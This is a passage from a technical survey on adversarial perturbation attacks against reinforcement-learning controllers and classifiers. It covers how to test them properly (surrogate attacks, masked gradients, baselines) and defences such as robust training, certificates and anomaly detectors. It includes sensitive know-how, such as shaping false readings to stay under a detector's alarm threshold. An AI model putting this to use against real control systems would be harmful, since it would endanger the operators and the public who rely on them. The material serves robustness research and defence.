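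A surrogate attack is sometimes stronger than a white-box attack, because another model's gradients can be more useful than the victim's own for finding harmful perturbations. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) studies image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning instead of the usual supervised method. PGD has difficulty finding harmful perturbations when it uses these classifiers' own gradients, but perturbations computed on a supervised classifier cut the accuracy of one of them to 8.29% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. These models only label images, so the result may not carry over to policies that control something.

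Knowing the weights can't put an attacker at a disadvantage, because an attacker who has them can also train a surrogate, compute the same perturbation and use whichever attack does more damage. If a surrogate attack beats a white-box attack with the same budget by more than chance would explain, the white-box attack has a poor objective or its search missed better perturbations. In either case, the victim is more vulnerable than the white-box result suggests.

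## Checking that an attack result means what it appears to mean

If a white-box attack does less damage than a surrogate attack, that suggests the test is faulty. Other faults are harder to see, so a reviewer can first check what the test measured and how large the perturbations were, then whether the attack's search worked, which baselines faced the same attack, and how many policies were tested.

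### Changed actions are not lost performance

Most PGD losses reward the attacker for changing the policy's action, so the share of changed actions is easy to report, but it may have little to do with the damage the attack does. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) attacks policies that charge and discharge the battery of a simulated building. Each policy receives 31 features, including the temperature, the electricity price and the battery's charge. One of these policies, trained with the PPO algorithm, chooses among 20 levels of charging and discharging.

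The table gives each result as a ratio to the result for the same building without a learned controller, so lower is better. Ramping measures how sharply demand changes. ACG and BB are existing gradient attacks.

| Attack | Consumption | Daily peaks | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Untargeted, ACG | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Untargeted, BB | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| Targeted, BB | 3.27 | 2.93 | 17.46 |

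The untargeted attacks changed about 99% of the policy's actions, but consumption rose by only 3% to 6% and the controller still saved electricity. Most of the new actions probably differed only slightly from the old ones, for example by charging the battery a little faster.

For the targeted attack, Broda-Milian and colleagues trained a second policy to earn the lowest possible reward. At each step this policy picked the worst action, and the attack searched for a perturbation that would make the victim take it. Every measure at least tripled. But the perturbations were about ten times larger than in the untargeted attacks, and shifted temperature readings by several degrees at every observation. The table therefore doesn't compare the two kinds of attack at equal budgets.

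Their *bifurcation* method is a compromise. It sorts the actions into two groups, charging and discharging, and shows the attack only the highest score in each. If the policy wants to charge, the attacker tries to lower

$$\max_{i \in \text{charge}} z_i - \max_{j \in \text{discharge}} z_j$$

below zero, where $z_i$ is the score of action $i$. Suppose fast charging scores 3.0, slow charging 2.9 and the best discharging action 1.5. An untargeted attack succeeds by closing the gap of 0.1, which only slows the charging. The bifurcated attack has to close a gap of 1.5, but it then reverses the decision. It doesn't need to reach one particular worst action, so it can work with smaller perturbations than the targeted attack.

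Some policies output a single number $y$, positive for charging and negative for discharging. The method gives the attack the pair $(y, -y)$ instead, so the attack can raise the second number above the first only by changing the sign of $y$. A direct attack on the squared change in $y$ would gain as much by moving $y$ from 0.3 to 0.9, which only charges the battery harder, as by moving it from 0.3 to −0.3.

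Broda-Milian and colleagues compared the two losses using PGD with 100 steps and a budget of 0.05. The second victim, trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), has a continuous output:

| Victim and loss | Decisions reversed | Consumption | Daily peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, direct | 4.2% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| PPO, bifurcated | 26.1% | 0.96 | 1.14 |
| SAC, direct | 27% | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| SAC, bifurcated | 95.7% | 1.24 | 1.93 |

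The number of reversals correlates with the damage much better than the number of changed actions does. The steps add up to a total distance of 9.4, so a short search can't explain why the direct attack was weak. The starting point might explain it, because the published algorithm starts from zero perturbation, where a squared-error loss has no gradient. The direct attack did move from that point, since it reversed some decisions, but a random start could have made it stronger.

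### Totals from runs that end early

The total number of violations in a run depends on how long the run lasts, so a more damaging attack can have a slightly lower total if it ends the run early. Fan and colleagues found that the circling drone in their safety tests broke its rules on 9.2% of steps at an attack budget of 0.01 and on 26.4% at 0.20. The share of runs that ended early rose from 4% to 94% between those budgets. At the lower violation rate, a full run of 300 steps would have 27.6 violations on average, while at the higher rate a run that ended after 100 steps would have 26.4.

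This happened in the published results, where the drone's average cost was 54.8 at a budget of 0.05 but 43.2 at 0.10. For this task, the main comparison covers only budgets up to 0.05, the range in which the total kept rising. Fan and colleagues disclose this, but it means they chose three of their 15 conditions after seeing how the measure behaved. If the total falls at larger budgets, a reviewer should ask for the rate per step and the share of runs that ended early. Researchers can also count the steps after a failure as violations, as Fan and colleagues did for their real robot.

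Reward alone can mislead in a similar way, by making larger perturbations look less harmful. For the drone flying along a corridor, the average reward under attack rose from 829 to 964 between the smallest and largest budgets, but the safety cost also rose, from 9 to 256. Without an attack, the drone earned an average reward of 1,137.

### Budgets before and after normalisation

Many policies rescale their inputs, often by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$. Changing a raw feature by $\epsilon$ then changes the rescaled input by $\epsilon/\sigma$. For two features with standard deviations of 0.1 and 10, a raw budget of 0.1 allows a change of one standard deviation in the first and a hundredth of one in the second. The same budget would allow a change of a tenth of a standard deviation in both if it were applied after rescaling.

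Fan and colleagues applied their limits to raw values, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues applied the limit for their digital attack to scaled features, so an epsilon of 0.05 means different things in the two studies. Testers can make a limit interpretable by stating the largest change it permits to each feature in that feature's original units.

Using the same perturbation budget for every feature can cause trouble even within one study, if the features are scaled differently. In the building simulation, solar generation and net consumption had much smaller numerical ranges than the other features. Broda-Milian and colleagues found that a uniform budget allowed perturbations many times larger than the features themselves. For a later, stealthier attack, they cut the budget for net consumption from 0.03 to 0.00048, in proportion to its range, which implies a range of about 0.016. The comparison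 of direct and bifurcated losses apparently used a budget of 0.05 for every feature, which would have let the attacker change net consumption by about three times its range.

The stealthier attack also did not change solar generation or the time features, and it kept every other feature between 0 and 1. Without this range limit, the attack produced impossible readings, such as negative sunlight. The limit alone reduced the damage by more than a third. Under all these restrictions, the attack raised the SAC policy's consumption measure by 0.085.

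Even these perturbations were stealthy only in a limited sense. A statistical test couldn't distinguish the altered observations from the originals when it compared them as two unordered collections, but it clearly separated them when it compared the changes from one observation to the next. Anyone who claims that an attack is undetectable should therefore specify whether the detector could use more than one observation at a time.

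### When PGD fails because the gradient misleads it

If PGD does little damage, the policy may be robust, or the search may have failed. A model has *masked gradients* if harmful inputs exist within the budget but following the gradient doesn't lead to them.

Suppose a designer tries to protect the earlier two-feature policy by rounding each feature to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to a feature now leaves the scores unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD never moves from the honest observation, and the policy appears safe at every budget. But if the attacker reports (0.449, 0.451) instead of (0.5, 0.4), the report rounds to (0.4, 0.5) and the policy switches from A to B. This attack needs a budget of 0.051, compared with 0.091 before the rounding, so the defence made the policy easier to attack. At a budget of 0.1, one random draw in 16 finds such a point, while PGD finds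 none.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers that one leading conference had accepted that year. Seven depended on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, within the limits that the defences' own designers had set. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

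- One gradient step does more damage than many.
- An attack without the model's gradients does more damage than one with them.
- An attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails.
- Random search finds harmful inputs that the gradient attack misses.
- A much larger budget does little more damage.

For policies, these signs are most reliable for the loss at a single decision. The return over a run can also depart from the expected pattern because a larger change to an action doesn't always make the action worse.

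#### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* shows several of these signs at once. Its classifiers, which control nothing, learn by guessing an image's label and earning a reward of 1 when the guess is right. The table gives the accuracy of a six-layer network on the CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Attack | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
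|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| PGD, L2 limit of 7.0 | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD examples made on the supervised classifier, same limit | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| PGD, max-norm limit of 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% |

The third row shows that harmful images existed within the limit used in the second row, even though that row suggests that reinforcement learning makes a classifier far more robust.

The attack's large budget should also have raised doubts about the result. An L2 limit of 7.0 is enough to change each of an image's 3,072 values by 0.126 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the limit grew from 0.25 to 7.0, accuracy fell from 75% to 5% for the supervised classifier, but only from 75% to 56% for the other.

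During an attack on the supervised classifier, successive gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. For the classifier trained by reinforcement learning, the cosine similarity was about −0.2, so each step tended to undo part of the previous one. The paper also attributes the attack's failure to small gradients, but each step in its formula for the L2 attack has a fixed length regardless of gradient size, so small gradients alone should not slow the search.

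The transferred examples are better evidence for the diagnosis than the results of AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks that probably ran under a different limit from ordinary PGD. AutoAttack's first component left the two classifiers with similar accuracy, 15.4% and 16.7%, which would support the diagnosis if the limits were the same. But the supervised classifier had scored only 5.0% under ordinary PGD, and a stronger attack with the same limit should not leave it with three times that accuracy. AutoAttack's results are also close to those for the max norm, under which the two classifiers differed little anyway.

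Transferred examples revealed less on a deeper network, ResNet-18. The classifier trained by reinforcement learning kept 75.4% accuracy when PGD was run directly on it and 66.9% on examples made on the supervised classifier. A surrogate can't supply strong examples if PGD also works poorly on the surrogate, and the supervised ResNet-18 kept 46.1% accuracy under direct attack. A pretrained version kept 67.6% under direct attack, but only 58.0% on examples made on another classifier. Gradients can therefore be a poor guide for PGD after ordinary training too.

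#### Finding the cause

Sometimes an attack fails because of its loss function. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tests these attacks on classifiers of ballot marks, gave iterative attacks a max-norm budget of 255/255. An attacker with that budget can replace the whole image, so every classifier should be 0% robust. One ResNet-20 was still 16% robust under an iterative attack using cross-entropy.

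Cross-entropy can fail as an attack loss when a model is very confident, because its gradient shrinks with the probability left for the other choices. If one score leads by 20, that probability is about two in a billion. If it leads by more than about 104, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to zero. This could easily happen with action values, whose scale depends on the rewards and can run into the hundreds. A loss based on the difference between two scores keeps its gradient however large the lead. So does the targeted loss of Balakrishnan and colleagues, whose gradient is largest when the target has almost no probability.

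A plot of the loss around one input can reveal other problems. *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* is a defence that applies random changes to each image it processes. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plotted its loss and found a spiky surface with many places where a search could get stuck. Holding the random changes constant made the surface much smoother, although one significant sticking point remained. Simple plots like these would have shown the defence's designers that their original tests were unreliable.

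A search can also get stuck without any defence designed to hide the gradient. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that extending PGD to 100 steps, with one starting point, lowered a hardened classifier's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. With 1,000 random starts, an outside evaluator lowered it to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images. The sampling error is about three percentage points either way, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, the small change from extra steps did not show that the search had found the worst perturbation.

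#### Adapting the attack to the defence

Athalye and colleagues handle operations such as rounding by running the real processing in the forward pass and using a smooth approximation only to compute the gradient. For rounding, the approximation is the unrounded value. In the two-feature example, PGD then lowers the first feature, raises the second and flips the action in six steps of 0.01. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in the forward pass as well was much less effective, or didn't work at all, on two of the defences they tested.

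A tester could handle the mobile-network controller's threshold for reassigning phones the same way, using the real threshold in the forward pass and a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a defence adds randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, just as patch attackers average it over camera views.

### Baselines that face a weaker attack

The strongest-cell rule, the baseline for the learned mobile-network controller, was tested only against random errors. Under these errors, its coverage rate rose while total capacity fell. If a baseline improves as the perturbation budget grows, it probably hasn't been tested against a real attack.

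Random errors can help. Suppose eight phones share cell A and two share cell B, and each could get 4 units of capacity if it had its cell to itself. The phones on A get 0.5 units each and those on B get 2. An error then moves two phones from A to B, where each could get only 3 units alone. The six left on A now get 0.67 each, the two that moved get 0.75, and B's original phones get 1. The lowest rate has risen from 0.5 to 0.67, although the total has fallen from 8 to 7.5.

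An attacker who wanted to make the rule perform worse would instead crowd phones into one cell. The attacker needs no gradient, because the rule handles each phone separately and the attacker can work out which phones the budget is large enough to move. Nobody has published such a test.

The learned controller and the rule should each face the strongest attack available against it, with the same limit on the same readings. As a first check, a tester can feed the rule the false readings computed against the learned controller. An attack designed for the rule could do at least as much damage as these readings do.

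Random noise is still a useful baseline for the attack itself, though the learned mobile-network controller was not tested with it. Broda-Milian and colleagues tested it on the building's PPO policy and found that uniform noise had no significant effect on performance at any budget up to 0.2. A bifurcated one-step attack, computed on a clone trained on recorded decisions, eliminated the controller's savings at about 0.13, which is good evidence that the direction of the perturbation mattered. A tester should also try the simplest harmful rule, since in the traffic study always reporting the longest permitted queue worked as well as using a surrogate.

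### Many runs of one policy

Repeating an attack on the same trained policy shows how much the result varies between runs, but not how it would vary between policies. If a test covers $P$ policies with $R$ runs each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{policy}}^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{PR}.$$

Running the same policy more times reduces only the error from variation between runs. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 between policies and 4 between runs. Fifty runs of one policy give an average with a standard error of 2.1, while ten runs of each of five policies reduce the standard error to 1.1.

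In some simulators, extra runs add almost no information. Broda-Milian and colleagues note that most of their simulated building's features follow a fixed record, so one year is nearly the same as the next. Their comparison of action types also rests on few policies. They conclude that choosing from a list of actions makes a policy more robust than producing a continuous output, because their stealthier attack raised the consumption measure by 0.025 for PPO with a list and by 0.104 for PPO with a continuous output. But the continuous version needed a different reward function and 80 times as much training, and either could have affected its robustness.

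The attacker's models can vary as much as the victim. The main results of Fan and colleagues use one victim for each simulated task. When they later attacked other running cars, the average cost for one car was 4.9 when the attack was trained on that car's own recordings and 102.4 when it was trained on another controller's. For a second car, the costs were 0 and 129.8. A tester who had trained the attack only once could have called either car safe. The attacker's models therefore also need several training runs, and the results should be reported separately for each victim.

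### A short checklist

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences for classifiers, recommends several of the checks below. For a policy, the results of each check should include the return, any safety cost and the length of the runs, as well as the attack's loss.

| Test | Expected result | Likely problem otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Double the number of steps, with enough total travel | Little further damage | The search was too short |
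| Use several random starts and keep the highest loss | Little further damage | The search got stuck |
| Try several losses, including one tied to long-run reward | No other loss does much more damage | The original loss aimed at harmless changes |
| Add random errors at the full budget | Much less damage than the attack | The size of the errors matters more than their direction |
| Attack a simple control rule, using the best attack against it | The learned policy still performs better | The rule is the safer choice under attack |
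| Transfer an attack from a surrogate | No more damage than the white-box attack | The white-box attack has misleading gradients or a poor loss |
| Adapt the attack to the defence | No more damage than the standard attack | The defence hides the gradient |

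## Training policies to withstand bounded perturbations

Balakrishnan and colleagues propose protecting the mobile-network controller with a secure enclave, encrypted reports, and training that makes the policy less sensitive to false readings. Other researchers check whether the reported measurements are plausible. These defences work at different points in the processing chain, so an operator has to match them to the attack:

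| Defence | Features altered in software | Reports altered in transit | Wrong measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Blocks access and hides the weights | Hides the weights | Hides the weights |
| Encrypted, authenticated reports | No effect | Prevents undetected changes | No effect |
| Robust training | Limits damage if training covered such changes | Limits damage within the budget | Limits damage within the budget |
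| Plausibility checks | Can detect features that don't match the readings | Can detect some changes | Can detect some errors |

Hiding the weights may give little protection on its own, because at 9 decibels the surrogate attack on the readings was nearly as damaging as the white-box attack.

Encryption protects a report on its way to the controller but doesn't ensure that the report is accurate. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, points out that an attacker may not have to falsify measurements, because phones under the attacker's control can create real load on a cell and report it accurately, passing every cryptographic check. Al-Eryani also finds that the O-RAN Alliance's security rules for AI protect models, training data and access, but include no check on whether an action suits the network's actual state.

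### Adversarial training

*Adversarial training* adds attacked experience to the data from which the policy learns. For the mobile-network controller it has three steps:

1. Train the controller normally by deep Q-learning.
2. Run it again while PGD perturbs the RSRP readings, and store the resulting states, actions and rewards.
3. Continue training on the stored experience.

Balakrishnan and colleagues varied the decibel limit during training to expose the controller to perturbations of different sizes. The method is convenient because it can start from a finished policy.

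Adversarial training is less reliable for policies than for image classifiers because a policy generates its own training data. If it fails constantly under attack, it may collect few successful episodes to learn from, whereas a classifier's training images keep their correct labels however badly the classifier performs. Zhang and colleagues found that simple adversarial training often made learning unstable.

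No training method can remove every weakness, because one false observation may fit several true states. Suppose a vehicle must steer left at position 0.4 and right at position 0.6, and the attacker can shift the reported position by 0.1. The attacker can report 0.5 in both cases, so a policy that uses only the current observation must respond to both in the same way and can't always be right. Zhang and colleagues prove that in some environments no such policy is best in every state under the worst attack, and that choosing actions at random can beat every deterministic policy.

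### Penalising a change of action

*Regularised training* keeps the ordinary training objective and adds a penalty when a perturbation within the budget could change the policy's preferred action. For Q-learning, Zhang and colleagues use a *hinge* penalty:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{DQN}} = \sum_s \max\Bigl\{\max_{\hat s \in B(s)}\;\max_{a \neq a^*}\bigl[Q(\hat s,a) - Q(\hat s,a^*)\bigr],\; -c\Bigr\}.$$

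Here $a^*$ is the action the policy prefers at the true state $s$, and $c$ is a small positive constant. The inner part finds the false observation $\hat s$ at which some other action scores highest relative to $a^*$. Training then adjusts the weights to lower that action's score relative to $a^*$. Once $a^*$ outscores every other action by at least $c$ at every permitted observation, the penalty stays at $-c$ and no longer affects training.

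In the earlier two-feature example, the policy scores A 0.1 higher than B, and an attack with budget $\epsilon$ can reduce that lead by $1.1\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attack can put B ahead by 0.01, so the penalty is 0.01 and training widens A's lead. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, A still leads by 0.045 under attack. If $c$ is 0.02, the penalty has then reached its floor, and training doesn't widen the lead any further in this state.

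A stochastic policy has no single preferred action, so the penalty measures how far its action distribution can move. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and a fixed covariance $\Sigma$, the *KL* penalty is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{PPO}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \bigl(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\bigr).$$

The MAD attack maximises this quantity, so each training step attacks the policy and then adjusts the weights to weaken that attack.

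PGD can search for the perturbation that maximizes the hinge penalty, but it may miss the worst one. Zhang and colleagues also use a *convex relaxation*, which replaces each non-linear unit in the network with straight-line upper and lower limits. This gives an upper bound on the true maximum penalty. Lowering that bound during training limits the penalty for every perturbation in the set, including any that PGD would miss.

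For the mobile network, Balakrishnan and colleagues apply the hinge penalty to the table of RSRP readings. PGD searches for the worst table within the decibel limit, and the processing chain converts that table into features for every candidate graph. The penalty therefore targets errors that false readings could cause, not those caused by the inconsistent features a digital attacker could create. Because it compares only the candidate connections, it also doesn't address false readings that change which phones the controller reassigns.

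### What the performance bound guarantees

The penalties are based on the earlier theorem by Zhang and colleagues, which bounds a policy's loss of value by a constant times the largest total variation distance between its action distributions with and without a perturbation. At a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is so large that the bound is informative only if this distance stays below about 0.01 in every state. For a policy with one normally distributed action, that limit allows the attack to move the mean by only 2.5% of a standard deviation. At a discount factor of 0.9, the distance only has to stay below 0.11.

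For a Q-learning policy that always takes the highest-scoring action, the distance is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes. The theorem therefore guarantees no loss if no permitted perturbation changes any action, but it doesn't rule out any possible loss if an attacker can change the action in even one state. Balakrishnan and colleagues say their regularised controller has guarantees on its performance loss, but they search for harmful readings with PGD, which can't prove that none exist. The penalty also covers only the states sampled during training, whereas the theorem depends on the worst of all states.

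### Results on defended robots and games

Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of training on simulated walking robots. The table gives the average reward, with the lowest result from five attacks on each policy:

| Robot and condition | No defence | Adversarial training | KL penalty, noisy gradient search | KL penalty, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, no attack | 3,168 | 174 | 3,523 | 3,704 |
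| Hopper, strongest attack | 734 | 42 | 1,403 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d, no attack | 4,620 | −11 | 4,912 | 4,487 |
| Walker2d, strongest attack | 914 | −12 | 2,468 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid, no attack | 5,271 | 234 | 6,624 | 6,401 |
| Humanoid, strongest attack | 884 | 98 | 6,074 | 4,690 |

The adversarially trained policies faced attacks on half their training steps and never learned to walk properly, even without attacks after training. Training used a weak attack that searches for observations with a low state value, so these results don't rule out better versions of adversarial training. Nie and colleagues credit ATLA, which trains an attacker alongside the policy, with a large improvement in robustness on similar tasks, though it requires more computation.

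The regularised policies did much better, even against attacks adapted to them. MAD used each defended policy's own gradients, and Robust Sarsa trained a new critic for each policy. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 policies with each method to check that the improvement didn't depend on a single run, and most of the regularised policies withstood the strongest attack better than the undefended ones.

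An attack that uses the defended policy's weights can still be a poor test of robustness if it has the same objective as the training. MAD lowered the reward of the Hopper policy trained with convex relaxation by only 7%, as expected for a policy trained to minimise the quantity that MAD maximises. The strongest attack, which combined MAD with Robust Sarsa, lowered it by 67%. A tester who used only MAD would have greatly overestimated the policy's robustness.

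The hinge penalty worked well on Atari games with a budget of 1/255 per pixel. In Freeway, PGD reduced the undefended policy's score from 34 to 0, and the regularised policy's from 33.9 to 23.7. In Pong, the regularised policy kept its perfect score of 21. Adversarially trained policies scored no better under attack than undefended ones in either game. However, Zhang and colleagues couldn't certify any action of the policies whose training used PGD, even in Pong, so those policies' scores under attack don't rule out a more damaging perturbation within the budget.

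### Results in the mobile network

In the mobile network, both methods recovered about 15% of coverage under attacks on the readings. The regularised controller kept this gain at a budget of 21 decibels. At the largest budgets, the adversarially trained controller did no better than the undefended one. Regularisation also helped when the attacker could reach only some of the phones, although training had assumed that every reading could change.

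Balakrishnan and colleagues describe the 15% as an improvement over the undefended controller. That controller loses 13% of its coverage at 9 decibels, and a 15% gain would offset almost all of that loss. The worst reported loss, 25%, lowers the rate from 0.31 gigabits per second without an attack to about 0.23, and the same gain would raise it to about 0.27.

It is unclear how strong an attacker the defended controllers faced. Balakrishnan and colleagues say they conducted the same attacks after training, which could mean they recalculated the false readings with the new weights or reused the old readings. If they reused the old readings, this was a transfer test rather than a white-box test, and an attacker who adapted to the new weights could do more damage. They report no digital attack on the defended controllers.

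### Defended controllers in the safety tests

Fan and colleagues attacked six defended versions of their simulated safety controllers. They refitted the attacker's models to each version, so the attack was adapted to the defended behaviour but still had no access to the victim's weights. The table gives the average safety cost at $\epsilon = 0.10$. The last three rows are variants of the KL penalty, with the names their developers gave them:

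| Training | Circling car | Circling drone | Running drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial, aimed at high reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Adversarial, aimed at high cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Uniform noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| KL penalty (kl) | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| KL penalty (klmc) | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| KL penalty (klmr) | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded |

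The defence worked best on the circling car, where it cut the cost under the surrogate attack from 96.8 to 0.8. An attacker using the defended car's own gradients raised the cost to 7.5, about nine times as high but still far below the 100.7 that the same method reached against the undefended car. The surrogate test alone would therefore have overstated how well the defence works.

Adversarial training gave inconsistent protection. It cut the circling car's cost under random noise from 48 to between 0.1 and 15, but left it at 65 to 72 under the computed attack. It seems to have made the running drone do worse under attack, but the undefended drone's figure of 65.6 is misleadingly low because the surrogate attack worked badly on it. A white-box attack at the same budget reached 267. The adversarially trained drones may just have been easier for a surrogate to imitate. The 0.0 for one regularised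 drone may also reflect a weak surrogate attack, so showing that the drone is safe would require a white-box check.

Making a policy robust can also reduce its performance on the task. One regularised running drone had a return of 553 without an attack, compared with 1,137 for the undefended drone. Fan and colleagues excluded another because its return was close to zero. Each table entry comes from 50 runs of a single trained policy, so differences between similar methods may not hold for newly trained policies.

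A slower controller can withstand some attacks without any robust training. In the running task, cars trained with a different safe-learning algorithm drove more cautiously and earned rewards of 721 to 794, compared with 853 for the faster car. They broke no rules at perturbation budgets up to 0.10, even under white-box attacks. At 0.20, their safety cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the faster car.

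Fan and colleagues also tried to weaken the attacker by corrupting the demonstrations it learns from. This usually weakened the attack on the circling drone but often strengthened the attack on the running drone. It also made the demonstrations much less useful for legitimate training.

### Training against printed patches

*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defends a robot policy against printed patches. The paper's attack draws the policy's attention, the weight it gives to each part of an image when choosing an action, towards the patch. The defence retrains only the part of the network that processes images. It penalises differences between the retrained policy's attention on altered images and the original policy's attention on clean ones. Two further penalties preserve the image features and the relations between relevant objects.

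In simulation, the undefended policy failed every task under attack. Earlier adversarial fine-tuning lowered the average failure rate only to 96.6%. The new method lowered it to 28.6%, close to the defended policy's 23.5% failure rate without a patch. For this test, the attacker recomputed the patch on the defended policy but kept the same objective. A patch that doesn't rely on attracting attention might cause more failures. Zhang, Yin and colleagues leave adaptive attacks by outside researchers to future work.

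In 100 trials per task on a real robot arm, the undefended policy succeeded in 72% of trials without a patch and 23% with one. The defended policy succeeded in 65% with the same printed patch. These trials show that the defence works on hardware, but they didn't test it against a patch recomputed for the defended policy.

### Certified bounds

A *certificate* is a proof that a guarantee about the policy holds for every perturbation in a stated set. The guarantee holds even against attackers who know the defended policy completely, so it doesn't depend on how well anyone searched for attacks. A tester still has to check that the set matches what a real attacker could do.

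Nie and colleagues certify robustness through the network's architecture, which prevents any action's score from changing by more than the largest change to any input. An attack can therefore change the policy's decision only if its max-norm budget is at least half the gap between the two highest scores. If those scores are 5.1 and 5.0, no attack with a budget below 0.05 can change the action.

Certificates often guarantee a smaller radius than the true one. In the two-feature example, an input change of $\epsilon$ can move A's score by up to $1.5\epsilon$. Dividing both scores by 1.5 satisfies the architecture's rule and shrinks the gap between them from 0.1 to 0.067. The certificate then guarantees a radius of 0.033, although the true radius is 0.091. The guaranteed radius is smaller because it allows for the two scores moving as far as possible in opposite directions, whereas a change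 to either feature moves both scores in the same direction.

*Randomised smoothing* works with ordinary networks. The policy adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before acting. A small attack then only slightly changes the distribution of noisy observations. If the policy succeeds in a fraction $p$ of noisy runs, and the attacker's total L2 budget over the run is $\epsilon$, its success rate under attack is at least

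$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\epsilon/\sigma\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A policy that succeeds in 90% of noisy runs still succeeds in at least 78% when $\epsilon = \sigma/2$, and in at least 61% when $\epsilon = \sigma$.

The total budget is a serious restriction, because changing each of 300 RSRP readings by 9 decibels gives an L2 length of 156 decibels for one table alone. Noise that large would swamp the readings, which are typically a few tens of decibels above the receiver's noise. A useful certificate for the mobile-network attack would need a different method or a much smaller budget.

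Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend smoothing certificates to a measure that gives more weight to bad runs. They replace the average return with

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\beta G}\bigr],\qquad \beta<0,$$

where $G$ is the return. If returns of 0 and 10 are equally likely and $\beta = -0.5$, this gives about 1.4 instead of the average of 5. Training with some aversion to risk generally raised the certified minimum, especially at larger budgets, but too much made the policies overcautious and lowered it again. The attacker's budget covers the whole run and uses norms such as L1 and L2, so the method doesn't directly cover a max-norm limit at each step.

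Smoothing also reduces performance. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) notes that the return a certificate can guarantee is far below what the same policy earns without noise. Its training method for Q-learning policies with discrete actions is designed to narrow this gap by enlarging the certified radius while the policy learns.

Two other studies certify different quantities. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) bounds the loss of value in the state-adversarial process and applies these bounds to networks with some weights removed. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) calculates how far observation probabilities can depart from the model before the loss exceeds what an operator can accept. This calculation suits sensor drift and modelling errors, and treats the departure as one fixed change to the observation model, not a new error chosen at each step.

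### Checking and filtering the measurements

Instead of making the policy tolerate false measurements, an operator can try to detect them. A simple check predicts each reading and adds up the errors over time. If $r_k$ is the prediction error at step $k$, a *CUSUM* detector calculates

$$S_k=\max(0,\;S_{k-1}+|r_k|-b)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_k$ passes a threshold. The allowance $b$ prevents ordinary noise from building up. An attacker who keeps every error below $b$ never raises the alarm, so against an adapted attacker the detector mainly sets a smaller perturbation budget. The policy still has to withstand whatever fits within it.

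*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) pairs a CUSUM detector with a conventional controller for a moving cart. The paper chooses its other thresholds from attack-free data or from simulations of an attacker who behaves randomly. Neither method accounts for an attacker who knows the detector and shapes the errors to avoid it.

Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, test a pool of neural networks, instead of a single one, against perturbations designed to evade a learned detector. A perturbation that evades some of the networks may not evade the rest. The pool detected these attacks with up to 94.2% accuracy in simulation, and with more than 99% when the operator also changed the physical grid. The hardest test for such a pool is an attacker who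 knows how the networks are trained and computes perturbations that work against many of them at once.

Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, filter a simulated driving policy's observations instead of raising an alarm. They average the outputs of three filters, one that adds random noise and two that reconstruct the observation from patterns in clean data. On a motorway, FGSM lowered the average reward from 30.6 to 5.9, and the filters raised it to 18.4. The attack used one gradient step on the unfiltered policy, so it did not account for the filters. An adaptive attacker would run PGD through all three filters and average over the random noise.

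#### When no detector can work

Al-Eryani asks when a monitor can be trusted at all if an attacker controls some of the measurements it reads. The monitor switches from a learned controller to a simple, verified fallback when the controller approaches an unsafe state.

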